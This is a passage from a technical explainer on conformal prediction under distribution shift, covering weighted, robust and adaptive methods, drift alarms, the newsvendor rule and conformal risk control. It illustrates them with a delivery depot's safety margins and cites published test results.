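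The bound becomes infinite when the new case has more than a share *α* of the total weight, because the calibration scores then have less than the required 1 − *α*. Suppose snow falls on 1 run in 1,000 in the calibration period and 1 in 10 in winter. A snowy run then has a weight of 100 and any other run a weight of about 0.9. If the depot has 100 calibration runs, none of them in snow, a new snowy run has 100/190 of the total weight, or 53%, so no finite margin is possible at a 90% target. The depot would typically need about 900 calibration runs for a finite margin. If it never snowed in the calibration period, a snowy run's weight is infinite, and more records from that period won't help.

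An infinite bound is a sign that the old records contain too little information about the new case. The planner then has to use a fixed buffer, postpone the run or ask someone to decide.

Large ratios are also hard to estimate. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026), this can leave weighted conformal prediction with far too little coverage, even if the shift is small overall. For example, 2% of winter runs might go to a new village that received 1 run in 100,000 before. The total variation distance is only about 0.02, but the ratio for those runs is 2,000, and a single such run in the calibration set could determine the margin. Wang and Goel cap the weights while estimating them and compensate by raising the coverage target by a small amount, which they also estimate from the data. The depot could ignore the new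 village and aim for 92% coverage instead of 90%.

Guaranteeing coverage for most individual calibration sets is even harder than guaranteeing it on average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports tests on four data sets with artificial shifts, where the target was 90% coverage with 95% confidence. One standard correction based on the largest possible weight was infeasible on three of the data sets, but corrections that accounted for how often large weights occur were feasible on all four.

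### Recency weights

When conditions drift over time, the planner may not know which inputs matter or whether their relation to the outcome is changing. A simpler approach is to give recent errors more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses weights that shrink by a constant factor *ρ* with each step into the past, so the latest case has weight *ρ* and the one before it *ρ*². The new case has weight 1, which is again placed at infinity. The planner must fix the weights before looking at the errors. If the data are exchangeable, the usual guarantee still holds.

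With a long history, the effective sample size is (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*), and the new case's share of the total weight is 1 − *ρ*. This share is also the lowest miss rate that gives a finite bound.

| *ρ* | Effective sample size | Lowest miss rate with a finite bound | Cases after a sudden change until the maximum loss is below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 1% | 299 |
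| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last column uses the paper's result that a sudden change *k* cases ago can reduce coverage by at most *ρ*ᵏ. For gradual drift, in which the total variation distance grows by at most *ε* per case, coverage falls by at most 2*ε*/(1 − *ρ*). A smaller *ρ* therefore adapts faster but can't support a low miss rate. A depot that wants misses on only 0.1% of runs would need thousands of past runs, some of which may be out of date.

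The paper tested recency weights with *ρ* = 0.99 on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Recency weights on the errors | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Recency weights on the errors and in fitting the model | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the errors alone restored most of the lost coverage but made the intervals 7% wider. Also prioritizing recent data when fitting the model improved its predictions and made the intervals 7% narrower than the original ones. On the same data in random order, all three methods had about 90% coverage, and weighting had no benefit. A planner who suspects drift should consider refitting the model before accepting a larger margin. Other methods adjust the margin after each outcome instead of fixing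 the weights beforehand.

### Margins for the worst case within a stated distance

A planner who doesn't know how conditions will change may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the change. Worst-case methods, also called distributionally robust methods, choose a margin that has the target coverage under every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data.

Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst-case margin is an ordinary quantile of the past errors, taken at a higher level, so finding it requires no complicated search. That level depends on the target coverage, the distance and how the distance is measured, but not on the errors themselves. The formula is simplest for total variation. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the worst-case coverage of a quantile at level *β* as *β* − *r* for a distance *r*, or zero if that is negative.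 To keep 90% coverage at a distance of 0.05, the planner uses the 95% quantile. At a distance of 0.1 or more, no finite margin guarantees 90% coverage, because the changed cases could all have arbitrarily large errors.

Cauchois and colleagues use measures that limit how much more likely any error can become. One is the chi-square divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. For a divergence *r*, the worst-case coverage is

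*β* − √(2*rβ*(1 − *β*)).

The depot's change from 20% to 50% wet runs has a chi-square divergence of 0.28. Guarding against every shift of that size requires a quantile level of 98.7%, and so a margin of 25 to 30 minutes on every run. The weighted method required only 20 to 25 minutes because it used the fact that rain caused the change. The same change has a total variation distance of 0.3, and no finite margin would guard against every shift that large. The choice of measure therefore matters as much as the choice of distance, and neither has an obvious meaning for a dispatcher.

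The planner is unprotected if the distance is too small and wastes capacity if it is too large. Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from variation within the calibration data. Their procedure looks for sizeable groups of cases with similar inputs and poor coverage, then chooses a distance large enough to give those groups the target coverage. They call the method heuristic because it assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data. The depot could use it to prepare for a wetter month, but not for snow if the calibration data include none.

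*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single distance with two numbers, the most that any case can move and the share of cases that can change completely. If ice could add up to 3 minutes to any run and 4% of runs could change without limit, a 90% bound would use the 94% quantile of past overruns plus 3 minutes. A dispatcher could discuss these numbers with drivers, but someone still has to choose them. The paper's experiments were on image classification.

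Planners can narrow worst-case margins by using what they know about how conditions have changed. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) applies the worst-case allowance only to the relation between inputs and outcome, and uses likelihood-ratio weights to handle changes in the mix of inputs. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, combined weighting with training that makes the model's errors more alike across conditions. On six data sets, this reduced the gap between actual and target coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. However, matching the overall distribution of errors protects only average coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, explain that intervals can remain unreliable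 for inputs whose own error distribution has changed.

Another option is to list the conditions that matter, such as summer, winter and roadworks, instead of using distances. A bound with 90% coverage in each condition also has 90% coverage in any mixture of them. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents a method for this and reports tests in 120 simulated regression settings, where the method's intervals were a median of 26.3% narrower than a baseline's. The planner needs calibration data from every listed condition.

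### Tests beyond the calibration conditions

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets with a 95% target. Their soft shift changed the mix of cases but kept some overlap with the old data. Their hard shift moved to conditions with little or no precedent, such as a power plant's hottest hours or an engine fault absent from the training data. The four conformal methods had these average results, with width given as a share of the full range of outcomes:

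| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Errors normalised by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted CQR, finite intervals only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

Under the soft shift, weighting raised CQR's coverage from 91% to 95% on the six data sets where the researchers knew the true ratios, and from 83% to 92% in the worst-covered group. But it also made 26% of the intervals infinite. Using the true ratios didn't help, as 28% were still infinite. The cause was a small effective sample size. It was 7 on the data set with the most infinite intervals, compared with more than 120 on the four data sets with almost none.

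Under the hard shift, weighted CQR gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average, and for every case on three of the data sets. Its finite intervals weren't always reliable. On tests of concrete older than any in the training data, it gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the actual outcome.

Decision-tree models failed badly outside the range of their training data, because a tree gives every input beyond its last split the same prediction. Lawal and colleagues trained models on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and tested them at 40%. Heating demand in the test buildings averaged 25.4 kWh per square metre, but two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. Coverage was between 2% and 4% for every tree-based method, with or without a conformal correction. The correction was far too small because it came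 from cases where the model had been accurate.

A Gaussian process model widens its prediction intervals as inputs move further from its training data. How much they widen depends on assumptions that the training data can't test. For a ship's gas turbine at speeds above the training range, one version's intervals covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes.

Interval width often does not show that coverage has dropped. *SteelAgent* (2026) used CQR with a 90% target to predict the tensile strength of steel and tested it on several kinds of held-out data. Coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, while the average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals. Coverage was lowest when the test data came from a source absent from the training data.

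The way a planner divides the records can create a similar mismatch even when conditions stay the same. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines, using many measurements from each engine. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals covered 96% of outcomes for new engines. When they divided the measurements at random, so that each engine appeared in both the training and calibration data, the intervals were about a quarter narrower and coverage fell to 90%. Coverage in the worst-covered stage of engine life fell from 90% to 78%. A depot that plans to use its margins for new vans or drivers should likewise calibrate on vans or drivers absent from the training set.

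The only data set recorded in the field over time came from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Lawal and colleagues trained and calibrated models on readings from before December 2004, then used the models to predict carbon monoxide levels through the winter. CQR's coverage was close to the 95% target on held-out readings from the earlier period, but its monthly coverage fell to between 86% and 93% from December to March. The cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its readings related to the actual carbon monoxide level. For any one input, at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the earlier range, so checking the inputs for unusual values would have revealed little. Only a comparison of the predictions with measurements from a reference instrument beside the sensor revealed the loss of coverage.

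## Updating the margin as outcomes arrive

A planner who learns each outcome soon after the event can use it to correct the next margin, without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for doing this. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets the margin for case *t* from past errors as usual, but at a working miss rate *α*ₜ instead of the target *α*. After each outcome the working rate changes to

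*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if not, and *γ* is the step size. With a 10% target, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9*γ*, which widens the next interval. A covered outcome raises it by 0.1*γ*, so nine covered outcomes cancel one miss.

### Ten runs with two step sizes

Suppose the depot's past overruns are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 8 minutes, so the 90% margin is 10.3 minutes. Ice then lengthens runs 3 to 6.

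| Run | Overrun | Working rate, *γ* = 0.02 | Margin | Working rate, *γ* = 0.05 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 min | 10.0% | 10.3 | 10.0% | 10.3 |
| 2 | 6 min | 10.2% | 10.2 | 10.5% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 14 min | 10.4% | 10.1, miss | 11.0% | 9.8, miss |
| 4 | 16 min | 8.6% | 10.9, miss | 6.5% | 12.1, miss |
| 5 | 15 min | 6.8% | 11.9, miss | 2.0% | 16.4 |
| 6 | 14 min | 5.0% | 13.2, miss | 2.5% | 15.7 |
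| 7 | 9 min | 3.2% | 14.8 | 3.0% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 12 min | 3.4% | 14.6 | 3.5% | 14.5 |
| 9 | 4 min | 3.6% | 14.4 | 4.0% | 14.0 |
| 10 | 7 min | 3.8% | 14.2 | 4.5% | 13.6 |

The smaller step leads to four misses and the larger one to two. With the smaller step, the margin peaks only after the ice has gone, and the working rate then takes another 30 covered runs to return to 10%.

A large step also has a drawback, because it can push the working rate below zero. If run 5 had also missed with *γ* = 0.05, the working rate would have dropped to −2.5%. No past error is large enough to serve as the margin for a miss rate of zero or less, so ACI would have returned an infinite margin for the next six runs. A long spell without misses can instead push the working rate above 100%, where the interval is empty and a miss is certain.

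Gibbs and Candès used a step size of *γ* = 0.005. In their theory, larger steps work better when conditions change faster, but the planner doesn't know the rate of change in advance. They tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. They show that a fixed miss rate failed for four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year windows varied around 90% by no more than chance would explain.

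### The long-run bound

ACI's guarantee concerns the average miss rate over many cases, and it needs no assumption about the data. The proof is short:

1. The working rate can't fall below −*γ*. Once it is negative the margin is infinite, so the next outcome is covered and the rate rises. For the same reason it can't exceed 1 + *γ*.
2. Adding up the updates over *N* cases with *M* misses gives a final working rate of *α*_end = *α*₁ + *γ*(*Nα* − *M*).
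3. Rearranging this gives *M*/*N* − *α* = (*α*₁ − *α*_end)/(*γN*).
4. Putting in the two limits on *α*_end gives

−(1 − *α*₁ + *γ*)/(*γN*) ≤ *M*/*N* − *α* ≤ (*α*₁ + *γ*)/(*γN*).

With *α* = *α*₁ = 0.1, *γ* = 0.01 and 1,000 cases, the lower limit is −9.1 percentage points and the upper limit is 1.1 points. Gibbs and Candès state the bound as a single figure, the larger of the two in absolute value, which guarantees only that the average over 1,000 cases is within about 9 points of the target. This is less of a concern for a safety margin because the 9 points apply to having too few misses. The depot would have between 9 and 111 misses in 1,000 runs, and however long it continued, its misses would never exceed a tenth of its runs by more than 11.

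The proof relies on the infinite margins. A planner who replaces them with a large finite margin loses the guarantee, because an outcome can still exceed a finite margin.

### Updating the margin directly

Quantile tracking avoids infinite margins by adjusting the margin itself:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + *η*(errₜ − *α*).

With a step *η* of 1 minute and a 10% target, each miss adds 54 seconds to the next margin and each covered run subtracts 6 seconds. If every error lies between 0 and *B*, the miss rate over *N* runs is within (*B* + *η*)/(*ηN*) of the target. For errors of up to an hour, that is 6.1 percentage points over 1,000 runs. The margin can also be slow to adjust, since growing by 20 minutes takes at least 23 misses.

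*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds two terms to quantile tracking, following the design of the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. Quantile tracking is the proportional part. The integral part adds up all past coverage errors and makes a larger correction as the total grows. The derivative part is a second model that predicts the next error's quantile, so the margin can grow before a busy season instead of after the first misses. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) leaves out this second model because its main forecaster already learns from incoming data. A planner must choose a setting for each part. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a common choice for the proportional part, scaling its step to the range of recent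 errors.

A fixed step keeps moving the margin needlessly when conditions are stable. The method in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shrinks the step over time so that the margin can settle. The disadvantage is that the margin adapts slowly if conditions change late. For example, if the step shrinks in proportion to *t* to the power −0.6, an initial step of 10 minutes falls to about 2 seconds by the ten-thousandth case. When conditions change, the planner can reset the step to a larger value. The long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare and the step doesn't shrink too quickly between them.

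Some methods for time series recalculate the interval from the sizes of recent errors, whereas the basic ACI update uses only whether the interval missed. EnbPI, which Chen Xu and Yao Xie introduced in 2021, trains an ensemble of models on bootstrap samples and predicts each past case with the models that didn't train on it. It sets the interval from the resulting errors and adds new ones as outcomes arrive. Their later method, sequential predictive conformal inference, fits a quantile regression to past errors to predict the next one. This helps when errors come in runs, as when one late van delays the next.

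### Wide after the accident, narrow before it

The main objection to ACI is that good long-run average coverage doesn't ensure that the next margin is good. A rule that repeatedly gives nine infinite margins and then an empty interval has exactly 90% coverage but is useless. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) acknowledge a criticism they credit to Bastani and colleagues, that ACI may reach its average only because errors in opposite directions cancel.

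Safety margins are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the depot uses *γ* = 0.01 and has 200 quiet runs without a miss. The working rate climbs from 10% to 30%, so the margin is at its smallest when a storm arrives. If the storm makes every run very late, the van could overrun 34 times before ACI returns an infinite margin. The overall miss rate would be 34 in 234, or 14.5%, which is within the bound.

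Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, compared the two kinds of accuracy in a simulation where forecast errors jumped once and then stayed stable. The gap between ACI's average miss rate and its target shrank in proportion to one over the number of forecasts. But at the 5,000th forecast after the jump, the next interval's coverage was still an average of 7.8 percentage points away from 90%, because ACI's fixed step kept changing the coverage.

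A strict limit on the average can even cause these swings. If each of 100,000 independent runs has a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 95. ACI with *γ* = 0.01 never allows more than 11 above the expected 10,000, so it has to widen the interval after bad luck and narrow it after good luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a limit that shrinks no faster than 1/√*N* does not increase the rate at which coverage errors build up in stable conditions, but any limit that shrinks faster does.

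One proposed method uses ordinary split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next outcome could push the number of misses outside set limits. It then issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, if there have been too many misses, or an empty one, which always misses, if there have been too few. A planner has no reason to force a miss, so it could leave out the empty intervals and still limit excess misses.

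#### Local guarantees and minimum widths

One reply to the objection is to guarantee performance over short periods. Gibbs and Candès's 2022 method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), runs eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. It averages their working rates, giving more weight to copies with a low recent pinball loss. Every copy keeps some weight, so one with a large step can dominate the average soon after a sudden change. The theory limits the average loss over every window of a chosen length, which Gibbs and Candès set to 500 cases. Under further assumptions about how smoothly outcomes vary, this also limits the error in coverage within the window. DtACI no longer guarantees the exact long-run average, but Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in practice.

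In simulations, DtACI adapted to sudden changes faster than AgACI, an earlier method that also combines several step sizes but evaluates them over their whole history. AgACI was slightly better in stable conditions.

Another reply is to set a minimum width. For example, the depot could keep its margin at 5 minutes or more, however quiet the roads have been. Li includes such a floor in a version of ACI and adds the total of all the increases it causes to the bound on the average. If that total keeps growing, the average may never reach its target. But because the floor can only enlarge margins, it affects only the limit on too few misses and leaves the limit on excess misses unchanged. A planner can therefore keep part of a fixed buffer as the floor without weakening the limit that matters for safety.

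A planner who knows the date of a change can also discard the earlier errors on that date and restart split conformal prediction. Li compared this restart with five methods that use only their own errors to adjust to a change. One of them, SAOCP, combines copies of an updating rule started at different times. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the next interval's coverage and 90%. The real data are electricity prices after a Texas market reform in December 2025 and US Treasury yields after 38 central bank decisions.

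| Method | Large simulated jump, 50th forecast | Texas prices, 50th day | Treasury yields, 10th day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with new errors only | 3.5 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| ACI | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| DtACI | 8.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| AgACI | 5.2 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| SAOCP | 8.0 | 34.1 | 7.2 |
| Conformal PID | 6.3 | 19.4 | 7.7 |

The restart performed best after the large jump and worst after central bank decisions, which changed the errors so little that earlier errors were still useful. DtACI did no better than plain ACI after the jump, and AgACI beat both, unlike in Gibbs and Candès's simulations. The more elaborate methods therefore had no consistent advantage in these tests.

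None of the methods adjusted adequately to the largest real change, the Australian electricity market's move to five-minute settlement in October 2021. A 90% interval set before the move covered 51.5% of the next 400 days. At the 50th forecast after the move, the best method's interval was wide enough for only about 45% of the remaining days. Li didn't test whether prices stayed stable over that period, so later changes may account for part of the shortfall.

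### Delayed and missing outcomes

The basic update needs each outcome before the next decision, but planners often commit to several decisions in advance. If outcomes arrive *τ* cases late, each working rate can depend only on the result from *τ* cases earlier. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that ACI then splits into *τ* separate, interleaved sequences. With a delay of five, cases 1, 6 and 11 belong to one sequence and cases 2, 7 and 12 to another.

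Each sequence can build up its own excess of misses, so the bound grows in proportion to the delay. With a delay of ten cases and the earlier settings, the limit on excess misses over 1,000 cases rises from 1.1 to 11 percentage points, which allows a miss rate of up to 21%. The limit on too few misses becomes 91 points, which is too large to constrain the miss rate.

How much harm a delay does depends on how long errors persist. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, as they might on a road that stays congested all afternoon, errors ten cases apart still have a correlation of about 0.6, so a late outcome remains informative. If the correlation is 0.1, it falls close to zero after two cases. El Halabi and Brandt therefore divide the delay by the time over which the correlation fades. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when the errors themselves persisted,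 but less reliably when only their spread persisted or when conditions switched between regimes.

Planners who forecast at several lead times can keep a separate margin for each. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) does this, updating the margin for forecasts *h* steps ahead using the outcome of the forecast made *h* steps earlier.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where some outcomes never arrive, using robots that receive a human correction only now and then. Its method updates the margin only when an outcome arrives, and divides the step by the probability of observing one. If the depot receives one log sheet in ten, each sheet moves the margin ten times as far as it would if every sheet arrived. In a test on Amazon's share price with 10% of outcomes observed, this kept coverage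 near its 90% target with small and medium steps, but large steps could produce very wide intervals. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states the guarantee for this kind of update in terms of expected coverage, so an unlucky selection of observed cases can still leave the actual average coverage off target.

The correction also assumes that the chance of observing an outcome doesn't depend on the outcome. If drivers hand in log sheets mainly after slow trips, the margin will be too large. If the depot cancels the runs it considers most risky, it never learns how long they would have taken, and no weighting can recover that information.

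A partly observed outcome is easier to handle. A shopkeeper who sells out knows that demand exceeded stock, but not by how much. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which the exact outcome is visible only if it falls inside the interval. Quantile tracking still works because its updates depend only on whether the interval missed. A method that stores error sizes, such as EnbPI, would be missing the largest ones.

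### Drift alarms

ACI changes the margin after every outcome, whether or not conditions have changed. A drift alarm instead tests whether the errors still look exchangeable. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues developed, do this with a running score:

1. Rank each new error among all the errors so far, and let *p* be the share, counting the new error itself, that are at least as large. Break ties at random.
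2. Start the score at 1 and multiply it by 1/(2√*p*) after each case. An unusually large error has a small *p* and raises the score.
3. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold such as 100.

If the data are exchangeable, the values of *p* are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 (apart from a small rounding effect that random tie-breaking removes). The multiplier then averages exactly 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, even if the planner checks it after every run for years. If overruns suddenly become long enough that every run gives *p* = 0.04, the score is multiplied by 2.5 each time, and the alarm sounds on the sixth run.

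The score shrinks during quiet periods, typically to a few billionths after 100 ordinary runs, and the same change would then take far longer to detect. The usual remedy is to restart the score from 1 whenever it falls below 1. The alarm then responds quickly at any time but will eventually sound by chance. With a threshold of 100, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 runs. That is only five days at a depot with 20 runs a day, so such a depot would need a much higher threshold.

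The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, because the alarm can miss a slow drift. Each new error joins the list of past errors used for comparison, which makes the next large error look more normal. An alarm shows that the errors have changed but not what the new margin should be. The planner can respond by resetting a step size, discarding old errors or switching to a fallback rule.

### A test in robot control

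*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ACI with CQR to steer simulated robots around an obstacle. At each moment the controller plans several steps ahead and predicts a safety value that must stay above zero. CQR puts a lower bound on that value, ACI adjusts the bound's level as the robot moves, and the controller accepts only plans whose lower bound is above zero. The target miss rate was 5%.

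Each setting was run 100 times with three types of random disturbance. A controller with no allowance for uncertainty never got the wheeled robot to its goal safely, and succeeded with the flying robot in 40% to 45% of runs. With ACI, every run succeeded, whether the intervals came from CQR or from simple absolute errors. CQR let the robots pass closer to the obstacle. The wheeled robot's smallest clearance was 0.3% to 0.6% of the obstacle's radius with CQR and 1.3% to 1.6% with absolute errors.

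Zhou and colleagues present the closer approach as an advantage because the robot wastes less space. But when disturbances were normally distributed, each one had a standard deviation of 2% of the radius in each direction, several times the smallest clearance. A hundred successes in a row are also compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of updating either, because it includes neither a conformal margin with a constant miss rate nor a fixed buffer. The paper describes its guarantee as high-probability safety, but it proves only ACI's guarantee on the average miss rate over time steps. A 5% miss rate over a path of 200 steps allows ten misses, and one of them could be a collision.

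## Choosing how much risk the margin should leave

Zhou and colleagues set their robots' miss rate at 5%, and the depot has mostly used 10%. Calibration can achieve either rate, so the planner has to choose based on how harmful a shortfall is compared with unused margin.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to stock before knowing the day's demand. Let *C*ᵤ be the cost of each unit of shortage and *C*ₒ the cost of each unit of surplus. For the depot, *C*ᵤ is the cost of a late minute and *C*ₒ the cost of an idle minute.

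Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that a run's overrun is no larger than the margin *m*. The cost of a run is the pinball loss at level *C*ᵤ/(*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ), multiplied by *C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ. Since the expected pinball loss is lowest at the quantile of the same level, the best margin is the one at which

*F*(*m*) = *C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ).

If a late minute is 99 times as bad as an idle one, the penalty for a late minute is 99/100 of the two penalties combined, so the best margin is the 99th percentile of overruns.

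A quantile regression can therefore minimise the expected cost directly. Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, used this equivalence to plan nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large UK teaching hospital. Their benchmark took the required quantile from past demand on the same day of the week. Compared with this benchmark, a quantile regression with many more inputs cut costs by 23%, or £44,219 a year, and a method that gave more weight to similar past cases cut them by 24%. Ban and Rudin also prove, for two models of demand, that a quantile calculated without such inputs can fail to converge to the best decision, however many records the planner collects.

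For the depot's 100 runs, the rule gives these margins:

| Cost of a late minute, in idle minutes | Quantile | Dry margin | Wet margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 min or less | 10 to 15 min |
| 3 | 75% | 5 min or less | 15 to 20 min |
| 9 | 90% | 5 min or less | 20 to 25 min |
| 19 | 95% | 5 to 10 min | 25 to 30 min |
| 99 | 99% | 5 to 10 min | 25 to 30 min |

In the last row, each margin is the longest overrun on record. A conformal margin at that level would need at least 99 runs of each kind, more than the depot has.

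The cost ratio doesn't have to be exact. Take the 19 calibration runs from the earlier example and suppose that a late minute is as bad as 9 idle ones. The best margin is then 17 minutes, and the lateness and idle time add up to the equivalent of 360 idle minutes. A planner who put the ratio at 7 would choose 13 minutes, and the total would be 364, about 1% more. Larger errors raise the total much more. It would be 583 with a margin of 4 minutes and 441 with a margin of 26.

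The rule also gives the cost ratio implied by a chosen miss rate. A miss rate of *α* is best only if a unit of shortage costs (1 − *α*)/*α* times as much as a unit of surplus. Moving from the 90th to the 97.5th percentile, a choice that matters for electricity reserves in California, therefore raises the implied ratio from 9 to 39. An airline makes the same kind of judgement when it picks a quantile for its fuel margin, and its fuel savings depend on that choice.

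### Where the rule breaks down

The newsvendor rule assumes that every late minute costs the same. In practice a short delay may cost almost nothing, while a long one disrupts the rest of the day. Suppose a delay of *s* minutes costs *c*·*s*². At the best margin, one more minute would save as much on late runs as it wastes on the others:

2*c* × (expected minutes late) = *C*ₒ*F*(*m*),

where the expectation counts runs that are on time as zero. The left side depends on how far the late runs overshoot, so no single quantile is right for every case. For example, let overruns be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 minutes on dry days and 12 in heavy rain. If *c* is 3.2 times the cost of an idle minute, the best margin covers about 90% of dry runs but about 97% of wet ones. A planner with such costs shouldn't use the same miss rate for both.

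Some harms have no agreed monetary value. A hospital can work out what an idle operating theatre costs, but its staff may refuse to assign a value to a patient's death. Any finite margin still implies a cost ratio, so the staff can at least calculate that ratio and ask whether they would defend it.

A legal limit on accidents can override the calculation. Suppose a regulator permits one accident in ten million flights, and one fuel shortfall in a thousand leads to an accident. The miss rate can then be at most 1 in 10,000, however expensive the extra fuel is. A conformal margin at that level needs at least 9,999 calibration flights. If a flight involves several such margins, their combined accident risk must stay within the limit.

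The margin can also influence the outcome. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) assumes that demand doesn't depend on the quantity ordered once the planner has accounted for the other inputs. The equivalent assumption would fail at the depot if drivers took longer when given longer slots.

### Equal miss rates, unequal overruns

Two margins can fail equally often but by different amounts. The depot's pooled 12-minute margin and its margin by case both failed on 10 runs in 100. If the overruns lie near the middle of their five-minute bands, those runs were late by a total of about 80 minutes with the pooled margin and about 25 minutes with the margin by case.

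A conformal margin does not reflect this difference because it depends only on one ranked score. If the longest of the 19 calibration overruns had been three hours instead of 26 minutes, the margin for 90% coverage would still be 17 minutes. The newsvendor rule would also give 17 minutes, because with constant costs an extra minute of margin saves the same amount on a very late run as on a slightly late one.

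### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction from miss rates to average losses. The planner chooses a loss, such as minutes late, that never rises when the margin grows and never exceeds some maximum *B*. Let *R̂*(*m*) be the average loss on *n* calibration cases with margin *m*, and let *T* be the highest acceptable average. The method takes the smallest margin for which

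(*n*/(*n* + 1))·*R̂*(*m*) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *T*.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most *T*, provided the cases are exchangeable and the largest available margin always keeps the loss within *T*.

The term *B*/(*n* + 1) treats the next case as if it will have the worst possible loss. The proof compares the chosen margin with the one the planner would choose if the next case's loss were already known:

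1. Let *m*′ be the smallest margin that brings the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases down to *T*.
2. The chosen margin is at least *m*′, because it assumes the worst about the new case.
3. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at *m*′ is at most *T*.
4. A larger margin can't increase the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen margin is also at most *T*.

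If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose the depot wants vans to be at most 2 minutes late on average, and counts any delay over 30 minutes as 30, so *B* = 30. With 19 calibration runs, the condition becomes

(total minutes late + 30) / 20 ≤ 2,

so the margin must leave no more than 10 late minutes in the calibration set. At 16.5 minutes, the two longest overruns, 17 and 26, exceed it by 0.5 and 9.5 minutes, which add up to exactly 10. The margin is therefore 16.5 minutes.

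The worst-case term takes up 1.5 minutes of the 2-minute allowance. If the depot had 190 runs with the same pattern of overruns, the term would shrink to about 0.16 minutes and the margin would fall to about 7.8 minutes. Vans would then be late on roughly a quarter of runs, usually by a few minutes. A depot that objects to frequent short delays also needs a limit on the miss rate.

Unlike a 90% conformal margin, this one responds to extreme cases. If the longest of the 19 overruns had been three hours, the margin would rise from 16.5 to 170 minutes. The cap doesn't prevent this, because that run would still count as 30 minutes late, and the total allowed across the calibration set is 10. The cap also weakens the guarantee, because a three-hour delay counts the same as a half-hour one.

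In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of each polyp that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. As with coverage, some splits exceeded the limit.

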